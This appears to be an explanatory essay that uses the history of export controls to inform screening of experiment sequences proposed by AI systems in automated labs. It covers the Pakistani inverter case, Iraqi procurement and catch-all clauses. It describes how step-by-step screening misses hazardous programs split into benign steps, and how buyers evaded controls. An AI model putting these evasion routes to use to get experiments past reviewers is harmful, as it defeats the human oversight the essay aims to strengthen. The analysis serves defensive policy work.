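# Export-control catch-all clauses and end-use analysis as precedents for reviewing AI-proposed experiment sequences

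## Control lists, catch-all clauses and experiments that are harmless one by one

Several AI systems now propose scientific experiments, which people or automated laboratories then carry out. If anyone screens these requests for danger, they usually compare them with a list of known hazards, such as the DNA sequences of dangerous pathogens. This method can miss a hazardous program of work whose steps are each ordinary, because a reviewer who looks at the steps one by one will pass them all.

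Governments faced this gap decades earlier in controlling exports of chemicals, machine tools and electronics. They began with lists of dangerous goods. Weapons programs bought goods that were not on the lists, so governments responded with catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item when its end use or end user is suspect. Officials also learned to judge whether a buyer's stated purpose was true, and sometimes to recognise a weapons program from the pattern of its purchases. Much of that record is public, including the failures, so it is a natural source of guidance on reviewing experiments proposed by AI.

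### Systems that propose experiments

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a recent, harmless series of AI-designed experiments. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a cloud laboratory, meaning an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. The language model GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots ran it, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The cycle ran six times. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell machinery instead of in living cells, and the test protein was a green fluorescent marker that biologists use as a standard. The best mixture cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous record. The preprint behind the announcement, Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*,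 reports 480 plates and 29,527 distinct mixtures over six months, while OpenAI gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. Either count is too large for anyone to have considered each mixture individually.

Software checked every design before the robots ran it. Smith and colleagues report that it enforced the plate layout, the controls, the number of replicates and the permitted volumes, and worked from a catalogue of the available reagents. These checks help establish whether an experiment will run properly, but they don't assess its purpose.

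No one knew the whole sequence at the outset, either. By the end of the second round, GPT-5 had suggested so many extra reagents in its notebook entries that the team asked it to rank them. The team bought those that were commercially available and added them to the catalogue for later rounds. From the fourth round, the model also had internet access and a copy of the paper with the previous record. A reviewer who had approved the first batch would have approved something narrower than what the project became. This hardly matters for a fluorescent marker protein, but the same loop could be used for other goals.

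Some other systems leave more of the work to people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists Google's Co-Scientist and a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, which proposed hypotheses that human collaborators then tested in the laboratory. AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves less of it to people. Its AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular-biology experiment and coordinate the instruments that perform it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared the reagents and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, and Turner does not think they establish that a novice could do dangerous work this way.

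*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that current systems generally recombine procedures already in their documentation or training data. If that is right, a proposal is new mostly in how it combines procedures, which a step-by-step check does not examine.

### The splitting problem

Splitting means dividing a hazardous program into steps or purchases that each pass review. An experiment sequence is a series of experiments that build on one another, whether a person or an AI system proposes them.

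Suppose a reviewer tests each experiment separately and approves a sequence if every experiment passes. The danger is a property of the whole sequence, so passing every test does not limit it unless every dangerous sequence contains at least one experiment that fails on its own.

That last condition is also the best argument for lists. If every route to a weapon requires a material that has no substitute, listing that material is enough, and the reviewer need not understand the rest of the program. Lists are easy to apply and hard to dispute, and where such a bottleneck exists they may provide most of the control needed. They are less reliable when a program can avoid the listed items, or when nobody has thought to list the one that matters.

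*OmnyraCloud* (Mathew), a project report produced with the research organisation Apart Research, describes a gap in biosecurity screening for cloud laboratories. Existing tools mostly inspect DNA sequences, so they have nothing to inspect when a workflow of benign steps has a dangerous objective but contains no synthetic DNA. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026), a hackathon report, similarly criticises review that looks at single reagents or steps and never at the whole experiment. Both reports describe early prototypes. They are useful for understanding the problem but are not evidence of how often it arises.

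Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) reports no public evidence so far of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project on its own, or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. The article also warns that a dangerous path might emerge from the way an AI agent pursues a permissible goal, a possibility with no close equivalent in the smuggling of goods. An AI system could propose a sequence of experiments that resembles a deliberately split program without anyone intending it, and a reviewer who checks each step separately would miss both.

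*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that an independent AI overseer predict the toxicity of each DNA or protein sequence that an agent orders from a cloud laboratory. Present screening looks for matches with known pathogens, so this test could catch a dangerous item that is on no list. But it would still assess each order separately, and could miss a danger that arises only when several orders are combined. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, describes screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment as largely voluntary, so a laboratory may run no test at all.

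### Lists, licences and end use

Export controls start from the fact that many useful things are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons-related applications. A pump can serve a dairy or a chemical-weapons plant. Knowledge and software can also be dual-use.

A control list is a published list of goods, materials, software and technology that need a licence before export. A licence is a government's permission for a particular export or class of exports. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, combines a military list with several others, and its main dual-use list is divided into categories such as nuclear materials, special materials, materials processing, electronics and computers. Exporters look up a product to see whether it needs a licence. The entries define products by what they are and what they can do, regardless of who the customer is.

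Catch-all clauses are based on an item's end use and end user. The end use is what the item will actually be used for, as distinct from what it could be used for. The end user is the person or body that will finally use it, who may not be the buyer named on the order. *EAR Part 744*, a set of slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines a catch-all control as a licence requirement that applies to particular end users or end uses when the item would not otherwise need a licence for its destination. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on dual-use exports, put these controls on unlisted items in a separate part from the provisions on listed items.

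In a hypothetical case, a hotel group orders forty air-conditioning units from a manufacturer abroad. The units are on no control list, and the manufacturer ships them. The next month a trading company orders forty units of the same model, for delivery to a site that the manufacturer knows to be a missile factory. The trading company is the buyer and the factory is the end user. This second order may need a licence, because the manufacturer knows where the units are going. The US missile catch-all, as Tongele and colleagues summarise it, extends to all items subject to the regulations, so in principle it covers air conditioners as well as gyroscopes. If the manufacturer had not known that the site was a missile factory, and no official had told it, the second order would have looked the same as the hotel's.

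If governments tried to close the gap by listing air conditioners too, they would have to license a vast ordinary trade to catch a handful of orders, and exporters would stop reading the list carefully. A catch-all clause avoids this by controlling the item only in suspect cases. However, it leaves exporters less certain, because they can no longer tell whether they need a licence just by looking the product up.

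### Four informal groups

Governments coordinate their lists and guidelines through four groups.

The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. It first met in June 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made largely with materials from the international chemical industry, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, a reference page from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They work by consensus and maintain common control lists of precursor chemicals, pathogens, toxins and production equipment.

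The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in the 1970s after India's first nuclear test. It sets guidelines for exports of nuclear material and equipment and of dual-use goods with nuclear applications, and it adopted a catch-all provision for unlisted items at its 2004 plenary. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. It aims to limit the spread of missiles, drones and the technology for making them. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods more broadly. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a US rule, states that the arrangement had 41 participating countries at the time and that its lists date from 1996 and have been revised annually since.

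The four regimes are informal groups that cannot order a company to do anything, and their guidelines take effect only through national law. NTI notes that participants in the Australia Group undertake no legally binding obligations. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) opens with "The Government of xxx", a blank for each participant to fill in, and reserves the decision on any transfer to that government's own judgment. An exporter therefore answers to the law and licensing office of the country it exports from. Two countries in the same group can follow the same guidelines and still decide the same case differently. The Australia Group was founded partly because some buyers had been taking advantage of differences between national rules on chemicals.

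### Item, transaction and program

Export controls use three units of review. The item is the thing being transferred, such as a chemical, a machine or a software file. The transaction is one proposed transfer of an item, including its quantity, parties, route and stated end use. The program is the larger effort the item would serve, which may involve hundreds of transactions with suppliers who don't know of one another.

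A control list specifies items, but a licensing officer deciding on an application reviews a transaction. The Australia Group guidelines apply to "each transfer", and their factors for judging an application are mostly facts about the parties and the deal: whether the stated end use is appropriate, what role brokers and other intermediaries play, whether any government has refused this end user before, and whether the end user has diverted earlier shipments. Yet the officer must answer a question about the program, because a government is to refuse a transfer if it judges that the items are intended for a chemical or biological weapons program, or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

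The same guidelines deal with parts and wholes to a limited extent. They warn against exporting a controlled component inside an uncontrolled machine, and against exporting an entire plant designed to make a weapons agent or a controlled precursor. Both warnings concern items that cross the border together. If a buyer assembles a plant from separate orders placed in several countries over several years, each government sees only individual transfers.

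A catch-all clause does not remove this difficulty, because it too formally reviews individual transactions, determining whether a proposed transfer needs a licence. The wider program affects that decision only to the extent that the reviewer knows about it. The US version applies when the exporter has knowledge of a prohibited end use or end user, or when BIS informs the exporter of one. Otherwise, a shipment to a weapons program can lawfully go out without a licence. The clause's effectiveness therefore depends less on its wording than on intelligence, records of past orders, and whether people who notice something odd tell the decision-maker.

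The three units carry over to the laboratory fairly directly. The item corresponds to a reagent or a DNA sequence. The transaction corresponds to one experiment submitted for execution, together with the requester's identity and stated purpose. The program corresponds to what the whole experiment sequence would achieve, and program-level review judges a set of purchases or experiments by that result. The dependence on knowledge carries over too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from a proposed action, including an experiment. The underlying system is designed to keep no memory between queries, so the guardrail could weigh a sequence only if someone included the earlier experiments in the query.

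The analogy between purchases and experiments looks weakest where export control relies on things that a laboratory may lack. An export has a seller, a buyer and a border, and the seller can ask the buyer what the goods are for. An AI system working inside a single laboratory may deal with no outside party, and if the hazard in its sequence is unintended, a reviewer has no false statement to expose. But the laboratory is better placed than a licensing office to see the whole sequence. The suppliers to a weapons program could be scattered over several countries, with each supplier seeing only its own orders. A cloud laboratory that runs every round of a project already has the whole sequence in its records, though a requester could avoid this by spreading the work over several laboratories.

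## 1970s to 1990: Pakistan and Iraq buy around the lists

### What the first nuclear lists covered

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first list was called a "trigger list" because exporting an item on it triggered a requirement that the buyer accept safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear goods stay in peaceful use. The list covered only specifically nuclear equipment, materials and technology, and left out dual-use goods, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011), a collection of declassified US cables with commentary.

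British law made the same distinction. Lord Trefgarne, a government minister, explained it to the House of Lords in July 1979 (Hansard, *HL Deb 09 July 1979 vol 401 cc645-7*). Goods with a general industrial use were available worldwide and were not controlled, even if they could also serve as parts of a nuclear facility. Equipment specially designed for nuclear facilities needed a licence, whatever the destination.

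This approach rested on the belief that listing specially designed equipment would be enough, because only a few countries made it and ordinary motors and power supplies would be of little use without it. That is reasonable if a nuclear program has to buy the equipment fully built, but a program that can build it from ordinary parts may never order anything on the list.

Britain's list also had gaps. In July 1978 the Energy Secretary, Tony Benn, answered a question about inverters that a German company had bought for Pakistan. He said that even equipment specially designed for a gas centrifuge installation had not been controlled at the time of the purchase, though it now was (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*).

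### The inverter orders

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. An inverter lets an operator control the speed of electric motors by varying the frequency of the alternating current supplied to them. Many industries use inverters, and so do centrifuge plants.

In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi from Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, an American-owned firm with a factory in Swindon. They already had reasons to suspect a centrifuge plant, but they saw no way to prevent the sale under British law and took no steps against it, as they explained in a note attached to Locke's *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (1978), a US State Department memorandum. The firm sent small shipments to Rawalpindi in 1977.

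In March 1978 a supply agent called Weargate asked the firm to tender for a much larger order on Pakistan's behalf. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, a doctoral thesis based on government files, values the order at £2 million. The firm's managing director, E. S. Harris, reported the enquiry to the Department of Energy himself. Pakistan claimed that the inverters were for a textile mill, but Harris pointed out that they were similar in specification to those in Britain's enrichment plant.

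Specialists from the state nuclear-fuel company, the Ministry of Defence and the Department of Energy concluded that the likely end use was an enrichment plant. Kit Burdess, a British diplomat in Islamabad, knew the textile factory and doubted the story because the factory had no means of spinning cloth and made its products from materials manufactured elsewhere in Pakistan.

These officials were doing end-use analysis, which means using the item, the quantity, the parties and their history to judge whether a stated end use is true. They seem to have done it well, but no law let them act on their conclusion, because inverters were on no control list and Britain had no catch-all clause.

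The British also had trouble persuading the United States, their closest ally. Allen Locke of the State Department agreed that inverters might fall within the spirit of the trigger list, if not its letter, provided that the British were right about the end use. But he told them that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. Joseph Nye, who handled nonproliferation at the department, questioned the quality of the British intelligence. Craig explains that the United States was concentrating on a different route to the bomb, a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. That deal was easier to notice than an order for power supplies because it involved a complete plant and an official contract.

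The Foreign Office decided not to ask Pakistan for an assurance about the inverters' end use. David Hannay, who headed its energy department, expected Pakistan to reply that they were not for a bomb. The government would then have to allow the export or openly accuse the Pakistanis of lying. An assurance may help if the buyer is reluctant to lie or if someone can check the end use later, but officials had little reason to expect either.

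### Would a refusal achieve anything?

The government could still add inverters to the control list and refuse the licence, but Pakistan might then have similar units made elsewhere or build them from ordinary components. An online archive has summarised the Foreign Office's file on this question, including the main arguments.

*Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter objecting to controls on inverters. According to the letter, inverters had many industrial uses, and controlling them would require many decisions, each depending on information about end use. Several countries made inverters, and even if all of them refused to supply Pakistan, the result might be a delay and some broken contracts.

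*Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* summarises a paper that reads like the manufacturer's own case. According to the paper, Pakistan already owned similar inverters from the earlier contract, and its qualified engineers knew how to maintain and repair them and had comprehensive information on the design. Pakistan could therefore have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make more, or build them from components on general sale. The firm's stake in jobs and profits did not make this argument wrong. Its personnel manager made much the same point to the *Guardian* in October 1978, saying there was "nothing magic about it."

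The other side argued that refusing exports would still delay Pakistan. *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) records the argument, made in a confidential note, that Pakistan would need significantly longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them ready-made. According to the summary in *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), the Foreign Office accepted that Pakistan already had the necessary technology and thought that delaying the program might be the best outcome available. The dispute was therefore about whether a delay of unknown length was worth the cost to exporters, since hardly anyone claimed that a refusal would stop Pakistan.

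Ministers put inverters under licensing from 9 November 1978 and refused the application. If officials had to explain this to Pakistan, they were to describe it as a general control on a type of equipment that could help build a centrifuge plant, and to leave out their specific suspicions (*Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises the instructions). The decision was about one buyer and one end use, but the only legal instrument available was a list entry, so the control applied to every exporter of such inverters and every destination.

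Because a British refusal would achieve little if another country filled the order, British diplomats approached other supplier governments from late October, starting from a list of countries that made inverters or could make them. Most replied sympathetically, but not all had the legal power to help. Japan could not then control inverter exports, according to *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023). The National Security Archive reports that Sweden worried about controlling goods not on the trigger list, and that West Germany was confident that its controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made significant dual-use purchases there.

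### What Pakistan obtained

A shipment of British inverters had already left for Pakistan in August 1978, while officials were still debating. The government assured an enquirer that it was an unrelated power supply of a common industrial and commercial type (*Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises the reply). A year later Frank Allaun, the Labour MP who had first raised the case in Parliament, asked why he had been told this when the shipment had proved relevant to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. The minister, Cecil Parkinson, replied in Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979) that he could not account for a decision by a member of the previous government. Two days later, in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), Allaun claimed that a third of the order had reached Pakistan before the ban, which Parkinson neither confirmed nor denied.

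Lord Trefgarne conceded that Britain had supplied "some frequency changers, otherwise known as inverters", but added that this was not the same as supplying the enrichment equipment itself. He was right, but an enrichment plant consists largely of parts that cannot enrich uranium by themselves. His answer shows that the habit of judging exports item by item had survived the affair.

The list entry didn't resolve the problem in Britain either. In 1980 officials again depended on the company, Emerson, which told the Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order for inverters. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) summarises a meeting at which officials discussed the likely end use and whether to amend the control order again. Since they were considering an amendment, the existing entry probably didn't clearly cover the new order.

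Pakistan then bought components too. In July 1980 two Pakistani officials came to Montreal with a list of parts for an inverter, according to DNA India, a news outlet that relays a 1984 *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on court records and interviews. Two small electrical shops bought the parts from the manufacturers, and the goods were repackaged and sent to Pakistan through the Middle East. Canadian authorities charged three people. The account is second-hand, but it matches the prediction in the British file's paper that Pakistan would look for the parts if it was denied the finished device.

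The refusal may still have helped in the Canadian case, because buying parts abroad in secret is slower and riskier than ordering them from Swindon, and here it led to arrests. By August 1981 the United States had made about 300 formal diplomatic requests to stop nuclear-related sales to Pakistan. Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed them that month in a report that the National Security Archive has published. He judged the effort relatively successful, especially against enrichment, because it forced Pakistan to make things it would have preferred to buy. He was not a neutral judge, because his agency had helped run the campaign. The CIA had warned as early as December 1978 that Pakistan might obtain the main missing parts of a centrifuge plant despite the suppliers' best efforts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and nobody knows when it could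 have done so without the controls.

The inverter debate suggests that an experiment reviewer who hears the objection "they could do this another way" should also ask how much longer the other way would take and whether anyone would be watching it.

### Iraq's suppliers before and after 1984

The best account of how early controls affected a determined buyer is *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 2002. It covers chemical and biological weapons and missiles, but not Iraq's nuclear program. UNMOVIC could compare Iraq's declarations with information from former suppliers and with bank and shipping records, so its account is much better supported than the fragments available on Pakistan.

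From the mid-1970s to 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major technology, equipment and materials that Iraq used directly in its weapons programs. About 80 foreign bank branches and dozens of shipping companies took part in the transactions. Iraq bought about 95 per cent of its chemical weapons precursors abroad, along with the vast majority of its chemical processing equipment. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, but not as dedicated weapons plants.

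Until the mid-1980s, no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology, so Iraq could at first buy them easily. It approached suppliers directly, signed contracts and paid through ordinary banks. Only some suppliers knew what they were contributing to.

In 1984, after UN investigators had found that chemical weapons were in use in the Iran-Iraq war, several governments began to license exports of certain precursors. Over the next few years the Australia Group coordinated these measures and extended them to equipment, and the Missile Technology Control Regime did similar work for missiles. UNMOVIC, citing Iraq's own acknowledgement, reports that the controls had a significant effect:

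| Program | Effect of the controls by the late 1980s |
|---|---|
| Chemical | Shortages of precursors and production equipment |
| Biological | Failed attempts to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated weapons plant |
| Missile | Disruption of a joint project with a foreign country, slower progress on others |

UNMOVIC does not estimate how long a delay these effects caused. But they are clear evidence that lists can work, because they all resulted from fairly short lists that some supplier countries applied.

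Iraq adapted by moving much of its buying to companies in countries that had no such controls or had not fully introduced them. It bought more of some goods than it needed and stored them, expecting access to get worse. Civilian bodies also placed orders for the weapons programs. The state organisation for oil refineries handled contracts for chemical weapons. The ministries of agriculture, oil and health obtained some of the laboratory equipment for biological weapons, and it is ordinary for a health ministry to order laboratory supplies.

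Iraq also used false end-user certificates. An end-user certificate names the final user of the goods, and licensing officers rely on it because they usually can't visit the site. Brokers working for Iraq obtained certificates in third countries that named non-Iraqi buyers, so officers who trusted them assessed the wrong end user. The goods went first to a neighbouring country, and an Iraqi shipping company took them the rest of the way. Iraq bought more than 1,000 tons of precursors this way, and in one case it used a false certificate to get several hundred tons of a key precursor from one supplier.

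The biological program got around the controls in a way that is harder to counter. Unable to import what it wanted, it took most of its production equipment from Iraqi facilities that had acquired it earlier for legitimate purposes. It also used a civilian plant that a foreign contractor had built to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. When the equipment suppliers asked about end use, they may well have received an honest answer that later stopped being true, so even perfect end-use analysis at the time of sale would not have helped. Materials or results from a properly approved laboratory experiment could likewise be used in a later one with a different purpose.

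Iraq's nuclear program, which UNMOVIC did not cover, also split up its purchases. *Illicit Procurement Infrastructure*, from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research organisation in Washington, describes how Iraq's central procurement office mixed items from several projects into new shopping lists, so that no list resembled any of the original projects. Iraq was trying to defeat foreign intelligence agencies that looked for patterns across its purchases, which implies that its managers saw such review as a threat. What inspectors later learned from the purchase records suggests the managers were right.

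The inspectors concluded that export licensing significantly slowed and limited Iraq's procurement before 1991 but did not stop it completely. They identified the weakness as licensing authorities' reliance on end-user certificates without on-site checks. They recommended effective controls by all potential suppliers, an international system for notifying exports and imports, and on-site verification. Few of these conditions existed in the 1980s, so Iraq's record is evidence of how partial controls performed and weaker evidence of what complete controls could do.

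### When the reviewer has other interests

Much of what went wrong in these cases happened even though someone knew or suspected the end use. In 1976 British officials suspected it but had no power to act. In other cases someone had both the information and the power to act, but had a reason not to.

The seller is the first reviewer of any export, and Iraq understood what sellers wanted. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, describes a German firm of seven people with annual sales of about one million marks. In 1987 it won a contract worth 27.4 million marks to make machines for Iraq's missile program, and it later agreed to supply a machine tool for the centrifuge program. In another case, two larger German companies saw through a cover story about a metal foundry's purpose and offered to build it anyway, according to the Iraqi scientist who led the buying mission. Iraq withdrew,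 partly because the companies had guessed the truth.

Harris of Emerson had taken his suspicions to the government, but a supplier's suspicions could also reach the buyer. In 1989 members of Iraq's centrifuge program attended a training course at a German company under false pretences. A company official noticed that they were asking sensitive questions and mentioned it to one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.

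Governments have commercial interests too. Matrix Churchill was a machine-tool maker in Coventry that Iraqi owners took over in 1987. Albright names it among four European suppliers to which Iraq gave drawings of individual centrifuge components. Iraq described the parts to some of these firms as samples for testing a machine tool it had ordered. British intelligence had informants inside Matrix Churchill and knew that its machines were going to Iraqi arms factories. Ministers still licensed the exports, partly to protect trade and partly because a refusal might have exposed a source. Customs later prosecuted three of the firm's executives for deceiving the government about the machines' purpose. The trial collapsed in 1992 after a former minister's evidence undermined the charge. In 1996, Sir Richard Scott's public inquiry found that the government had relaxed its policy on exports to Iraq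 without telling Parliament.

A catch-all clause would not have helped much here. The machines needed licences and officials had end-use information, so the system worked up to the point of decision. The people deciding then privately weighed the end use against their other goals.

Craig finds a similar pattern in British policy towards Pakistan, with the government taking nonproliferation seriously until it became expensive. Ministers were willing to control inverter exports, expecting this to cost exporters a few million pounds. In the same year they pressed ahead with selling Jaguar strike aircraft to India, a deal worth about £1 billion, although the Americans argued that it would frighten Pakistan and make its nuclear ambitions harder to restrain.

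The lesson for reviewing experiments is mostly about institutions' incentives. A cloud laboratory that earns money from every run it approves, or a developer that wants its system to produce an impressive result, has an interest in accepting a plausible stated purpose, and more information about the experiment sequence would not remove that interest. Keeping a written record of what the reviewer knew at the time of approval, and letting someone with nothing to gain inspect it, might at least make that interest harder to act on.

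### Official thinking by 1990

As early as November 1978, Britain told other suppliers that the trigger list had a potentially serious loophole, because it missed "gray area" goods that were not specifically nuclear but could help build a nuclear facility. Britain also treated Pakistan's scattered orders as parts of one project. The Wilson Center's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan*, an archive record of the US cable that passed on this assessment, summarises Britain's reasoning that the "piecemeal" purchases pointed to a centrifuge plant for weapons-grade uranium. This was an early case of procurement pattern analysis, which means inferring a hidden program from many purchases or enquiries taken together.

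The rules changed much more slowly. Britain wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to list dual-use goods, but the group did not agree for several years. Meanwhile, Britain and the United States tried to persuade other governments case by case. Albright argues that the rules lagged because supplier countries repeatedly underestimated how determined and capable the buyers were, and because Western governments closed particular loopholes only after a major scandal. For Iraq, the scandal came after the 1991 Gulf War.

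By 1990, few officials could still believe that controlling specially designed equipment was enough. The Australia Group and the missile regime had both accepted that ordinary industrial goods could contribute to weapons programmes, but they responded largely by listing more of them, usually after someone had already bought the item. A US initiative of 1990 began instead to make the licence depend on what the buyer intended to do with the goods.

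## 1990 to 2004: the catch-all clauses are written

### The American rules

The American initiative of 1990 extended an older, narrower rule. According to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a talk by a Commerce Department official, the US government realised in the 1970s that other countries could make weapons with common goods that normally needed no licence. In the early 1980s it responded by controlling any item bound for a nuclear end use, whether for weapons, reactors or fuel. Under such a rule, British officials would not have needed to discuss amending the control list again in 1980 for Pakistan's inverters, provided that someone knew the end use.

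The nuclear rule did not cover chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Shortly before and during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States discovered that Iraq had used simple dual-use goods to make all three. The United States was also removing many goods from its own control lists as the Cold War ended. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 but fewer than 13,000 in 1999, and Nilsson estimates that over 95% of American exports were by then off the main dual-use list. A catch-all clause suited this policy because the government could stop requiring licences for most ordinary trade and still have a legal basis for blocking the few orders that worried it.

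President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Message to Congress Reporting National Emergency* (1991) describes the three regulations that followed in March. Two of them added items to the control lists and took effect immediately. One raised the number of chemical weapons precursors that needed a licence for most destinations from 11 to 50, and the other required a licence to export certain equipment for chemical and biological weapons to 28 destinations.

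The catch-all clause was still a proposal when President Bush reported to Congress in June 1991. It would require a licence for any export if the exporter "knows or is informed" that the item is destined for chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Americans would also need a licence to knowingly assist such a project in other ways, or to take part in designing, building or exporting a whole plant for chemical weapons precursors.

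### What "know" means

The knowledge standard is how much an exporter must know or suspect before a catch-all clause applies. The American standard requires less than certainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) explains that it covers both positive knowledge and "awareness of a high probability". Officials can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them, so declining to ask questions does not protect a company.

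Nilsson described the standard more loosely, telling his audience that a reason to believe was enough. The nuclear rule once used the phrase "know or have reason to know". According to a footnote in the current version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, shortening this to "know" did not reduce anyone's responsibilities.

In 2004 BIS proposed to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not", and to judge exporters by what a reasonable person would have concluded. Under the old wording, an exporter who put the chance of a weapons use at 55% could fairly deny being aware of a high probability. The new wording would have removed that defence. BIS argued that little would change, because companies that thought a weapons use more likely than not already applied for a licence or gave up the sale, which may be true of careful companies. The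 old wording is still in use and, according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), was central to a BIS settlement in July 2025, part of a $140 million resolution with a supplier of chip-design software over exports to China.

### Europe adds a test of suspicion

The European Union was removing controls on trade between its members, so it needed common rules for goods leaving the union as a whole. Otherwise a buyer could obtain them through whichever country had the weakest export controls. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994) set up a common regime, which applied from July 1995. Article 4 deals with unlisted goods in three provisions:

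- If the authorities have informed an exporter that goods "are or may be intended" for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles able to deliver them, the exporter needs a licence.
- If the exporter is "aware" that the goods "are intended" for such a use, the exporter must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
- A member state may also require notification from an exporter who has "grounds for suspecting" that the goods are intended for such a use.

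The suspicion test was optional for member states, and it has since become stricter in those that use it. Under the 1994 version, a suspicious exporter only had to notify the authorities, who could then require a licence. Under the present regulation, a member state can make the licence compulsory as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspecting that the goods "are or may be intended" for a weapons use. Britain, then a member, adopted a version that let a suspicious exporter go ahead after making all reasonable enquiries and satisfying himself that the goods would not serve a weapons program.

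By May 2026, 16 of the 27 member states had adopted the suspicion test, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). That count includes Belgium, where the test applies only in Flanders and Wallonia. The *Information Note* (2022) had listed only eight member states. Some of this increase may be late reporting, because Italy was not among the eight even though the Italian law cited in 2026 had been in force since 2018.

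### The international groups follow

Many countries had written catch-all clauses into national law before any of the four informal groups put one in its public guidelines. BXA, as BIS was called until 2002, reported in the late 1990s that a substantial majority of the groups' members had such clauses. The Australia Group adopted its clause in Paris in June 2002. The Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures* (2002) reproduces the press release, which described the clause as the first in any export control regime's public guidelines. The guidelines committed all participants to having a catch-all clause, so a country that had relied on its list alone had to change its law.

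The clause has the same two main triggers as the EU regulation. An exporter needs a licence for unlisted items if the authorities have told it that the items "may be intended" for use in connection with chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter that is "aware" that the items "are intended" to contribute to such activities must notify the authorities. The clause has no suspicion test. In 2002 it was in a separate part of the guidelines that applied only to participants. By 2015 it had moved into the main text, which the group encourages all governments to follow.

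The United States did not fully match the clause until 2005, although it had promoted the idea for over a decade. According to the 2003 Code of Federal Regulations, the American "know" rule for chemical and biological weapons covered unlisted goods but still applied only to weapons activity in or by certain listed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended the rule worldwide, citing the Australia Group's guidelines.

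The Nuclear Suppliers Group added its own clause at its 2004 plenary in Göteborg. Under this clause, members should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". The clause leaves each country to decide, through its licensing practice, what the exporter must know and whether the authorities must first give notice.

The catch-all clause is also narrower than the group's rules for listed goods. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), members should refuse listed goods for an enrichment plant that is outside international inspection, even if nobody has shown that the plant is for a bomb. The catch-all clause covers only explosive activity, which the guidelines define as work on a nuclear explosive device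 or its components. If inverters had still been unlisted, a government would have had to connect the centrifuge plant to a weapon to stop Pakistan's order under this clause. Most governments would probably have made that connection, but Pakistan could have disputed it. The American nuclear rule avoids this problem because it covers both explosive activities and fuel-cycle work without safeguards, and has done so since a revision published in the Federal Register (1994).

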